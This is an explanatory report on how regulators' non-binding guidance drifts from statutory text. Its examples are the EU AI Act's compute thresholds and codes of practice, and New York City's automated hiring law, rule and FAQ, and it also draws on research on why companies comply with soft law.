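# How regulators' guidance departs from the text of technology law

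## Statutes, binding rules and guidance

Regulatory guidance is any text in which a regulator explains how it interprets or will apply a law, but which is not itself legally binding. It usually takes the form of guidelines, recommendations or pages of frequently asked questions (FAQs). Guidance ranks below statutes, which are laws passed by a legislature and here include EU regulations. Companies rely on guidance because technology statutes often use broad terms, while compliance departments need to know whether a specific practice is allowed. Problems arise when guidance is so much more specific than the statute that following the guidance may no longer mean complying with the statute.

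The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of a "general-purpose AI model", which Article 3(63) defines as a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition contains no number, but the European Commission gives one on a web page, its *General FAQ*. According to the FAQ, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit for counting the computation used in training) and if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

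The figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), where the Commission calls it an "indicative criterion". A model above the threshold falls outside the definition if it does only a narrow job well, as in the Commission's example of a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model below the threshold can still meet the definition if it proves to be general. The Commission says that the guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also says that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Ignoring the threshold therefore breaks no rule. A company whose model took 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train can be fairly sure how the Commission would classify it, but much less sure how a court would.

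### Two statutes and the bodies that apply them

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which EU legislators adopted in April 2016 and which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of personal data. As an EU regulation, it binds directly in every member state without national legislation to enact it. Organisations must have a legal basis for using personal data, and individuals have rights such as access and erasure. Much of the text uses open wording, such as "legitimate interests" and "appropriate" security measures. The European Commission warns on its explanatory pages about data protection that only the GDPR's text has legal force, that the pages create no enforceable right or expectation, and that their content may change without notice.

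National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. Their heads sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), together with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. Article 70 of the GDPR empowers the Board to issue guidelines, recommendations and best practices. The guidelines apply generally but are not legally binding. The Board can also take binding decisions, which settle disputes between national authorities over particular cases.

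The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It now prohibits nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. High-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications, must meet requirements on risk management, data and human oversight. Transparency duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes. The Act imposes no duties on the remaining systems, which were estimated at about 85% of the total when it was proposed. Under a separate chapter, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure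 the models against theft.

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of these models. Under Article 3(47), every reference in the Act to the AI Office means the Commission.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late, and banned systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises and impose fines. For these companies, the Commission both writes the guidance and enforces the rules, whereas under the GDPR the Board writes guidelines and the national authorities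 bring the cases.

### The order of legal force

The instruments differ in whether they create duties, whether a court must follow them, and whether a company that follows them gains a presumption of conformity, meaning it counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise.

| Instrument | Example | Creates duties? | Must courts follow it? | Presumption of conformity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | GDPR, AI Act | Yes | Yes | Decides which instruments carry one |
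| EU delegated or implementing act | An act moving the 10^25 FLOP threshold | Yes | Yes, unless the Court of Justice strikes it down | Only for "common specifications" |
| US rule made by notice and comment | Federal children's online privacy rule | Yes | Yes, if the agency had the power to make it | No general equivalent |
| Harmonised standard | Quality management standard for AI providers | No | They apply the presumption until someone rebuts it | Yes, once cited in the EU's Official Journal |
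| Code of practice | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | No | No | No, though signatories may use it to show compliance |
| Guideline | Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | No | No | No |
| FAQ | The Commission's AI Act FAQ | No | No | No |

Delegated and implementing acts are the EU's binding secondary rules. The Commission uses delegated acts to supplement a statute or amend its non-essential parts. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, extend that period by three months, or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. Implementing acts set uniform conditions for applying a statute, usually after a committee of member state representatives votes on them. The amended AI Act calls for an implementing act on regulatory sandboxes, the controlled settings in which companies test AI under supervision.

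The two compute thresholds differ in legal force. The 10^25 figure is in Article 51, and the Commission needs a delegated act to change it. A provider that crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks and, if it disagrees with the classification, must justify its objection. The 10^23 figure is only in the guidelines, so the Commission can change it by publishing new ones. It has already written that its approach may change as technology and the market evolve. Crossing the 10^23 threshold has no automatic legal effect, because the legal test is still the statute's open-ended definition.

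US agencies make binding rules mostly through notice and comment, in which they publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the significant ones and issue a final rule. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write such a rule. The agency later extended the rule's definition of "personal information" to persistent identifiers, such as those in cookies, through an amendment that took effect in 2013. Websites must obey that definition as they would the statute, but the FTC staff's FAQ about the rule is not binding.

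Harmonised standards are an odd case, since private standards bodies write them and nobody has to use them. The Commission requests a standard from the European standardisation organisations and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), one standard, on quality management, had been published by the time of the update, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. If standards are not delivered, the Commission may adopt "common specifications" by implementing act. These carry the same presumption, and Article 41 lets a provider depart from them if it can justify a solution that is at least equivalent, which is close to a duty to comply or explain.

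A code of practice has less legal force. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in a process with more than 1,400 participants. The European Commission states in its questions and answers that the Code "does not impose obligations". Articles 53 and 55 of the Act let providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Providers who follow neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. In recital 41 of the 2026 amendment, the legislators state that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

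For that reason they also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Articles 53 and 55 still mention providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure is gone. According to Recital 41, providers can rely on codes that the Commission has found adequate. Recitals help a court interpret a statute, but they are not operative law. If the Commission finds the Code inadequate, Article 56(9) still allows it to lay down binding common rules by implementing act.

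Guidelines create no duties for companies, but they do have some legal effect. Article 96 of the AI Act obliges the Commission to write them, and Article 99 requires member states to take them into account in their rules on penalties. In *Grimaldi* (1989), the Court of Justice held that national courts must consider Commission recommendations, which are similar to guidelines, but need not follow them. The regulator may have less freedom to depart from its own guidelines. Merijn Chamon, in *Soft Law and Challenges to Access to Justice*, points to the Commission's competition guidelines, which limit the Commission's discretion because it is also the main enforcer. Chamon argues that this effect disappears where one body writes the guidance and another enforces the law. Companies are still expected to comply, but they have no matching assurance that the enforcer is bound by the guidance. The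 EDPB's guidelines fit that description fairly well.

A non-binding text does not become binding because its recipient believes it is. Chamon describes a case in which the Dutch customs authority granted an authorisation to a competitor of the steelmaker ThyssenKrupp and claimed that a Commission conclusion had obliged it to do so. The legislation only required national authorities to take such conclusions into account. The Court of Justice held that the authority's belief did not make the conclusion legally binding.

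FAQs come last, and they can be wrong. On 25 August 2026, a month after the amendment took effect, the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the AI Act still gave 31 December 2030 as the date from which the Act covers older high-risk systems that public authorities use. The amended Article 111(2) sets the deadline at 2 August 2030, so anyone who planned around the FAQ's date would be almost five months late. Under the site's *Legal notice*, the Commission accepts no responsibility or liability for the information there.

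### Soft law, and the American categories

European lawyers call most of the instruments in the lower rows of the table "soft law". Francis Snyder's classic 1993 definition describes soft law as rules of conduct that in principle have no legally binding force but may still have practical effects. Linda Senden later refined this definition, and Chamon describes her version as often relied on. It covers rules of conduct in instruments that have no binding force as such but may have certain indirect legal effects, and that aim at practical effects and may produce them. Senden's definition can include cases such as Article 99, where a non-binding guideline feeds into binding rules on penalties.

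Chamon finds even this rather vague and turns to Fabien Terpan's test, under which a norm is hard law only if it lays down a sufficiently clear obligation and somebody can enforce it. Otherwise it is soft. Terpan also grades enforcement, from control by courts to monitoring to none. The General-Purpose AI Code would fall in the middle, since its commitments are detailed and the AI Office monitors how signatories carry them out. The test is awkward for statutes because a provision in a binding law can also be soft if it is too vague to set a clear obligation.

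Senden and Ton van den Brink distinguish soft law by function. Some steers policy where no statute exists, while "post-legislative" guidance explains a statute already in force. The guidance discussed here is post-legislative. Chamon grants that such guidance can usefully clarify a provision, but warns that it can also slightly change the meaning of a binding norm.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires notice and comment for legislative rules, which create new rights or duties under power that Congress has delegated. It exempts interpretive rules, in which an agency explains how it reads a statute or regulation, and general statements of policy, in which an agency explains how it plans to use its discretion. Neither has the force of law. A court may find an interpretive rule persuasive, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges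 must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means.

The labels matter because a court may strike down a legislative rule issued without notice and comment, even if the agency calls it something else. EU law has no such three-way split, and a single Commission document can contain several of these types. In American terms, the passage on what counts as a general-purpose model is interpretive. The Commission also promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories who had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith, which would be a statement of policy.

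### Why legislators leave terms open

Guidance departs from statutory text partly because of the subject matter. The Commission says in its guidelines that it is not feasible to list precisely the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, because models and their uses vary so much. It chose training compute because this combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, and providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for generality. A legislature that wrote such a proxy into its definition would have to amend the law to change it.

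Amending a statute takes the full legislative procedure, so drafters put lasting language in the articles and leave the figures for someone else to set. The Commission calls the AI Act "flexible and future-proof" for this reason, and lists the parts that it may adapt itself, including the catalogue of high-risk uses and the 10^25 threshold. Legislators used the same method as recently as July 2026 in the new ban on intimate-image systems, which requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards from a provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material. A recital gives examples such as data cleaning, refusal training and output filters. A fixed list in the article would have become outdated quickly and shown anyone trying to evade the ban what to work around.

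Open wording can also cover more than its drafters intended. The original AI Act treated certain AI "safety components" of products as high-risk. Two years later, the Parliament and Council concluded that the definition was too unclear for providers to apply and might extend the high-risk category further than the risks justified. They rewrote the definition in the statute rather than leaving the problem to guidelines, and added that AI used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or non-safety quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

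## What it means for guidance to drift from a statute

Drift is a gap between what regulators ask for in guidance and what the best reading of the statute requires. The best reading is the one that the court with the final say would adopt after full argument. In technology law that court has often not ruled yet, so a claim of drift is partly a prediction of how it would rule.

Guidance widens a duty if it asks for more than the statute does, and narrows it if it asks for less or exempts companies that the statute covers. Companies pay to comply with a wider duty and have lawyers to object to it. Narrowing mostly hurts the people the statute protects, who may never learn of the change.

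Guidance can drift from a statute when a regulator adds a number or test that the text lacks. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act prohibits hiring practices that disproportionately screen out one racial group or sex without a business justification, but it doesn't specify a percentage. Federal guidelines add one, the "four-fifths rule". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the women's selection rate is four-fifths of the men's. Federal agencies generally treat any lower ratio as evidence of discriminatory impact. The European Commission's compute threshold for general-purpose models is a similar addition.

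Guidance can also suggest a way to comply with a duty that ends up replacing the duty. In *Soft Law and Challenges to Access to Justice*, Chamon cites a classification of EU agencies' soft law that treats "acceptable means of compliance" as a separate category. Such guidance does no harm as long as companies may comply in other ways and the regulator still checks whether they meet the duty itself. Drift begins when companies and the regulator treat the listed steps as the whole duty. The four-fifths rule carries this risk. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb", but Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that employers and software developers have strong incentives to aim for it. An employer with a ratio of 0.81 meets the rule but may still be discriminating unlawfully.

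### What drift is not

Regulators have to interpret a statute to apply it, and most guidance is ordinary interpretation. Guidance has not drifted from the statute if the regulator chooses a defensible reading, gives reasons for it and acknowledges the alternatives.

An agency also doesn't drift from a statute when it fills a gap the legislature left for it. Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to write the children's privacy rule, so the details in that rule carry out the statute. A deliberate gap is usually easy to recognise because the statute names the body that should fill it and often the procedure. If the statute called for a rule and the agency issues an FAQ instead, it has skipped that procedure, and its defence that it was filling a gap is much weaker.

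When a regulator chooses not to enforce a legal duty, the duty still applies. New York City's law on automated hiring tools took effect on 1 January 2023, but the city began to enforce it only on 5 July. An employer who ignored it that spring broke the law but faced no penalty. Non-enforcement is harder to distinguish from a change in the duty when a regulator announces that it will not enforce the duty and sets no end date, since companies will then plan as if they were exempt.

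Political scientists use "drift" for two other things. The first is "bureaucratic drift", which Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast analysed in articles of 1987 and 1989. In their account, a statute is a bargain between, say, two legislative chambers and a president. The agency can later move policy towards its own preferences, and the change can survive if at least one party to the bargain prefers the new outcome and can block a correcting law. Bureaucratic drift is measured against what the enacting coalition wanted, whereas this report measures drift against what a court would take the text to mean. These can differ, since legislators may be happy with guidance that softens a law they passed for show. Bureaucratic drift also covers binding rules and patterns of enforcement, while the drift discussed here occurs only in guidance.

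"Policy drift", which Jacob Hacker described in a 2004 article on the American welfare state, occurs when a law's effects change because the world has changed while the text has not. It requires no act by an agency. The usual example is a minimum wage that inflation erodes. New York's hiring law covers tools that issue a "simplified output" such as a score. If employers switched from scores to written summaries of each candidate, the law might cover fewer tools even though its text was the same. New guidance can correct policy drift, but if a regulator stretches the old words too far to do so, the guidance itself drifts from the statute.

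### A test in four steps

The following test separates drift from interpretation in a particular passage of guidance.

1. Quote the words of the statute that create the duty, with any definitions and exceptions.
2. List the readings that a court could accept.
3. State what the guidance asks, as an instruction to a company: do this, or do not bother with that.
4. Compare. If the instruction lies outside every reading on the list, the guidance has drifted. If it matches one reading but the regulator presents that reading as the only one, the guidance has added certainty that the text lacks, and a later ruling will show whether it widened the duty, narrowed it or got it right.

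The second step, listing the statute's possible readings, largely determines the result and is the most open to manipulation. A company that dislikes a guideline will list few readings, which makes the guideline look like a departure from the statute, while the regulator that wrote it will list many.

An old objection to this test is that an open text has no meaning until someone with authority interprets it. The regulator's reading would then supply the meaning, and guidance would have nothing to drift from. Bishop Benjamin Hoadly preached in 1717 that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the true lawgiver, and American legal realists later held similar views about judges.

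The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard reply in a 1958 essay and in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If a rule forbids vehicles in a park, it clearly covers a car, which falls in the settled core of the word "vehicle". Roller skates and toy cars fall in what Hart called the penumbra, where the word's meaning is unsettled and an official has to choose. Without a core, people could not follow a rule unless an official was there to interpret it. On final authority, Hart argued that a scorer's ruling in a game may be final and still be wrong, because the scorer is applying a scoring rule. If the score were simply whatever the scorer chose, the players would be playing a different game. This reply is even stronger for regulators than for judges, because a court can overrule a regulator's reading of the statute.

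Part of the objection still holds. Lon Fuller, who answered Hart in 1958, imagined local patriots mounting a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet it is not obvious that the rule forbids it, so even the rule's core depends on its purpose. In the penumbra, anyone who alleges drift is arguing that one reading is better than another, and reasonable lawyers will disagree. The fourth step is therefore conclusive only when guidance excludes a clear case, includes a clear non-case or contradicts express words.

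### New York City's hiring law: the statute and the rule

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* suits the test because the city produced a law, a binding rule and an FAQ as separate texts. The law forbids employers to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for racial and sex bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

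The law covers a tool if its output is used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Software that rejects applicants with no human involved is clearly covered. The law excludes junk mail filters and spreadsheets, as long as they do not materially affect people. A score that a recruiter weighs along with other things falls between these cases. A court could hold that such a score "substantially assists" if it makes a real difference to who advances, or only if it is a major factor, or, most narrowly, only if it is the leading factor.

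The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined the phrase in a rule adopted in April 2023. It covers an employer who relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and a work sample 20%, the tool is exempt because the score does not outweigh every other criterion, although most people would call 40% substantial. The other two tests, sole reliance and overruling, are closer to replacing a decision than to assisting one. The rule interprets the phrase as narrowly as is acceptable, and perhaps slightly more narrowly than that.

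The September 2022 draft also covered output that served to "modify" a conclusion, but the final rule omits that word. The department said it changed the definition after public comments "to ensure greater focus". But the final definition of machine learning covers more software, because it drops a condition about how developers refine their models.

The department acted through a binding rule, so none of this is drift by guidance. It published two drafts, held a hearing on each and then adopted a text with the force of law. The law itself penalises violations of rules made under it. An employer who stays outside the rule's definition has followed a binding text, and anyone who thinks the rule too narrow would have to ask a court to strike it down. If the department had put the same definition in an FAQ, the law's own words would have kept their full force, and the 40% employer would have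 been relying on a reading that a court could reject.

The rule may still be bureaucratic drift. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The study focused on auditors, who would sell more audits under a broad definition, and some of the researchers had filed comments on the draft. The department's own account confirms that comments led to the change, but the department had heard from advocacy groups as well as employers. Neither source settles whether the council members who passed the law wanted a broader definition.

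### New York City's hiring law: the FAQ

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its FAQ on the law, two business days before enforcement began, according to Ray, Sislak and Freedberg's *NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Guidance on AI Regulations*. The FAQ's definition repeats the law's phrase but omits the rule's three situations. This definition has not drifted from the law, but an employer who read only the FAQ might pay for an audit that the rule does not require.

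The FAQ goes further on geography. The law applies "in the city", without elaboration, which could mean where the employer uses the tool, where the employer is based or where the job is. The department chose the job's location, and says the law applies if the job is at a New York office at least part of the time, or is fully remote but associated with one. This reading is sensible, and the department presents it as simply what the words mean. It exempts a recruiter in Manhattan who screens people for jobs in Chicago, and it covers a recruiter in Chicago who fills a post with one day a week in Manhattan. If a court decided that the law depends on where the tool is used, the department's test would have narrowed the law for the first recruiter and widened it for the second. A law-firm alert on JD Supra (2023) cited the FAQ and presented its test as the law's scope. Researchers have understood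 the scope differently. Wright and colleagues describe the law as covering employers located in the city, while Groves and colleagues describe it as covering positions whose primary workplace is there.

The guidance on audit data is a clearer case of widening. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and an auditor could try to estimate them, for instance from names. The department says in its FAQ that auditors cannot use such inferred data. The rule provides for "historical data", which employers collect while using the tool, and "test data", which is any other audit data. Auditors may use test data when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. For historical data, the ban follows fairly naturally from the word "collect" in the definition. But neither the law nor the rule bars inferred data from test data, and the department says in the same FAQ that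 it has set no requirements for test data.

The ban matters in practice because 83% of the audits Gerchick and colleagues examined lacked race or sex information for some applicants. They also found an audit that relied on randomly generated scores for fictitious applicants. Estimating race from names is error-prone, so the department may have had good reason to forbid it. But it could have put the ban in the rule, whose draft it had already revised twice.

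The FAQ also narrows the law. The law requires the notice to let candidates request "an alternative selection process or accommodation". The rule requires instructions for requesting either one, "if available", and adds that employers need not provide an alternative process. In the FAQ, the department asks only for instructions on requesting a reasonable accommodation under other laws. The words "if available" might excuse an employer who has no alternative process. But an employer who has one and copies the FAQ's list into its notice omits something that both binding texts require. This is the best-supported finding of drift in the three texts, and the drift works against job applicants.

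### How employers responded

Wright and colleagues tested what effect the law had four months after enforcement began. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They drew the 391 employers at random from a list that was mostly firms that had hired Cornell graduates and leading internship providers. The researchers checked everything the students found, and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports then emailed the employers to ask for corrections.

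| Employers | Number | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the rule's definition depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output internally, so two firms using the same software can have different duties. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit proves neither compliance nor a violation. Employers may also lawfully send the notice by email, which the students would not have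 seen because they submitted no applications.

The best evidence that the definition itself kept the numbers down comes from the employers' replies. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. To comply, one of the others had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. Most employers never replied, so the 23 may not be typical. Even so, their replies suggest that the rule mattered more than the FAQ, because the FAQ does not help employers decide whether a tool "substantially assists".

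Published audits may also be more favourable than unpublished ones. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell team's sample of audits were below 0.8, and auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024, and 53% of those audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Employers were evidently willing to publish some unfavourable results. The reports still covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

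In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city department had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state auditors also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the comparison measures how carefully the department read those audits and cannot show how many employers wrongly considered themselves exempt.

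According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, carries out these bias audits. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows such proactive enforcement, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that it gives the department no proactive powers of investigation. The law's text favours Timko and Schmidt's view, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct "any violation" and does not mention complaints.

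Enforcement may change faster than any of the texts. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget and more staff, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. A stricter department could pursue employers who post defective audits or none at all, but it could not fine an employer who gives a score 40% of the weight and an interview the same weight unless it first amended its rule or a court struck down the definition.

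## How non-binding guidance comes to bind in practice

Companies often follow guidance they could lawfully ignore, because departing from it may leave them worse off than complying. The most detailed evidence of their reasons comes from the United States. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), by Nicholas Parrillo, draws on interviews with 135 people with experience of how federal agencies use guidance and how companies respond.

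Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, held the interviews between September 2016 and July 2017. Of the interviewees, 48% worked in industry, 26% were career officials, 19% worked for non-governmental organisations or unions, and 7% fell outside these groups. Of the 100 who did not work for an agency, 58 had worked for one before. The interviews covered eight areas of regulation, and nearly half the interviewees were experts on either the Environmental Protection Agency or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Parrillo began with a few well-connected people and asked each for further names. This method suits a subject that depends on unwritten expectations, as a review in the online law journal Jotwell noted, but it cannot show how common a practice is. Haeder and Yackee, who surveyed 41 FDA policies for *Policies that Bind?* (2020), saw a clear need for more quantitative research.

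According to Parrillo, companies tend to follow guidance if they need the agency's approval in advance, deal with the agency continually, employ staff whose job is to satisfy it, or would find an enforcement case very costly.

### Fear of enforcement

The regulator that writes guidance often also decides whom to investigate, so a company knows that departing from the guidance might prompt a case. The company may be right about the law, but it can establish that only after an investigation and perhaps a lawsuit. An executive at a drug manufacturer told Parrillo that the company multiplies the probability of enforcement by the damage it would do to the business, then weighs the result against the benefits of departing from the guidance.

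Suppose a firm has a turnover of €10 billion and the statute caps fines at 3% of turnover, as the AI Act does for providers of general-purpose models. The largest possible fine is €300 million. The firm sees a 10% chance that the regulator will bring a case and a 50% chance that a court would then accept the regulator's reading of the statute. The expected fine is:

0.10 × 0.50 × €300 million = €15 million

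The firm will follow the guidance if doing so costs €8 million, even though it thinks the guidance is as likely to be wrong as right. It would do so even if it thought the regulator had only a 27% chance of winning in court.

An enforcement case also costs a company money in legal fees, management time and lost business, whether or not the regulator wins. If *p* is the chance of enforcement, *q* the chance that the regulator then wins, *F* the fine and *L* these other losses, the expected cost of departing from the guidance is *p* × (*L* + *q* × *F*). The table shows this cost under different assumptions.

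| Situation | *p* | *q* | *F* (€ million) | *L* (€ million) | Expected cost of departing (€ million) | Cheaper choice if following costs €8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 50% | 300 | 0 | 15 | Follow |
| Guidance is probably wrong | 10% | 20% | 300 | 0 | 6 | Depart |
| Regulator rarely brings cases | 2% | 50% | 300 | 0 | 3 | Depart |
| Fine is a tenth of the maximum | 10% | 50% | 30 | 0 | 1.5 | Depart |
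| Same fine, heavy other losses | 10% | 50% | 30 | 70 | 8.5 | Follow |
| Same fine, firm openly refuses | 100% | 50% | 30 | 0 | 15 | Follow |

The size of the fine a firm expects strongly affects whether it follows guidance, and the legal maximum is a poor predictor of that fine. In *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), a case about a cartel in heating pipes, the European Court of Justice held that a simple calculation based on total turnover cannot produce an appropriate fine. With the other assumptions in the original example unchanged, the firm would depart from the guidance if it expected a fine below €160 million, or 1.6% of its turnover.

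Even when the fine is low, other losses can put pressure on a company. Adam Kushner, who once ran civil enforcement at the EPA, told Parrillo that companies settled partly because a case would take a refinery's top safety manager away from the refinery. Publicity matters more in some fields than in others. In the share-price studies Parrillo reviews, companies accused of accounting fraud lost about seven times as much market value as they could expect to pay in penalties, damages and settlements, while companies accused of environmental violations lost roughly what they could expect to pay. Investors apparently expect customers to leave a company that cheats them, but not one that harms third parties.

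The last row of the table separates firms that quietly depart from guidance from those that contest it. A firm that tells the regulator it will not comply can expect a case, so even a modest fine makes open refusal expensive. It will contest the guidance if following it would cost more than the case, for instance because the firm would have to give up a profitable product. A former product manager in consumer finance told Parrillo that, for a bank, a business line worth $10 million or $20 million would not justify antagonising the regulator, but one worth $100 million might.

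Neither quiet departures nor compliance gives the courts anything to rule on. If 20 firms each spend €8 million to comply, together they spend €160 million on a reading of the law that may well be wrong. One lawsuit could settle the question for all of them, but the firm that brought it would bear the cost and risk alone. Baruch Fellner, a lawyer who represents employers, described this free-rider problem to Parrillo and said even trade associations struggled to get their members to pay for challenges to workplace safety guidance. Guidance that has departed from the statute can therefore stay in use for years, even if many companies suspect it is wrong.

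The calculation also understates the pressure on a firm that could not survive losing. The US health department excludes 3,000 to 4,000 people and firms a year from Medicare and other federal health programmes, and several hospitals closed soon after it excluded them. A hospital facing exclusion has reason to settle even if it has a good legal argument, because a single loss could close it and wins in other cases would not make up for that.

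### Approvals and goodwill

A company that needs a licence is under even more pressure to follow guidance, because the regulator can withhold or delay its decision without bringing a case. Drug companies design their clinical studies around FDA guidance for this reason. If a company proposes a different design, a former official told Parrillo, the agency often replies that the company may go ahead but that the choice "will be a review issue". The company must pay for the study before it learns whether the FDA will accept the design, and may lose $100 million if the FDA does not.

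Two comparisons suggest that the need for approval itself leads companies to follow guidance. Carmakers cannot sell a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and a delay of a year or two could let a competitor get ahead, so they do what the certifying office wants. Paper mills need new emissions permits every five years under the same statute, but an old permit stays valid while the EPA considers a timely application. A former senior EPA official said the mills push back harder than carmakers. Pesticide makers follow guidance closely until the EPA registers a product. After that, the agency can cancel the registration only through a long procedure, and the makers feel free to refuse its requests.

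Banks depend on their examiners' goodwill because examiners visit regularly and almost always find some breach of a complicated rulebook. A bank wants the examiner to treat that breach as an honest mistake, so it follows guidance to show good faith. A former Federal Reserve official who had advised banks told them never to answer an examiner with "it was only guidance". One examiner criticised a bank on the basis of an article the examiner had written for a Federal Reserve magazine. The bank's advisers thought this improper, but the bank chose not to argue. These banks were responding to informal pressure, though some financial regulators also impose a formal duty to comply or explain.

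Companies may overestimate the danger of retaliation, but even a mistaken fear can change what they do. Several people with long experience of the FDA told Parrillo that fears of retaliation were overblown, and one said that the scientists who review new drugs would not know about an enforcement dispute elsewhere in the agency. A study of permits in six states offers some evidence that companies' records matter at the EPA, because those with fewer past violations got their permits faster. But the study measured compliance with binding law, so it does not show that the EPA punishes companies for departing from guidance.

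### Lighter treatment for those who follow

Regulators can also reward companies. Under a 1995 policy, the EPA reduces penalties for firms that audit themselves and report the violations they find. In a statistical study that Parrillo cites, Toffel and Short found that firms that reported their own violations of air pollution law had fewer inspections afterwards. Such rewards put firms that stay outside a formally voluntary scheme at a relative disadvantage. Signing an AI code of practice brings comparable benefits.

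Companies willingly follow guidance that narrows a duty, as long as they trust the regulator to keep its word. The US Securities and Exchange Commission issues "no-action letters", in which its staff promise not to recommend enforcement against a particular transaction. The letters have little legal force, but the agency appears never to have pursued a recipient who relied on one in good faith. Guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency is slightly less dependable, and one company's environmental lawyer put the protection it offers at 98%.

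A company that finds guidance too strict can ask the agency for an exception, but the patients or consumers a statute protects rarely take part in individual cases. Neil Eisner, a former senior lawyer at the Department of Transportation, had never heard of an NGO taking part in such a case there. Parrillo therefore recommends that agencies consult such groups when they write the guidance.

### Compliance staff, contracts and advisers

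In a large company, the people who decide to follow guidance are often not lawyers. From 1991, US sentencing guidelines encouraged companies to set up compliance programmes, and many of the compliance officers who run them have no legal training. They copy new guidance into company policy, train employees on it and check whether they obey it. Employees must then follow the policy, whether or not the guidance is legally binding. A former Federal Reserve official told Parrillo that compliance officers at banks do not care whether a requirement comes from a rule or from guidance. Drug companies have separate regulatory affairs departments, and a lawyer who deals with them said that their staff regard any disagreement with the FDA as a failure.

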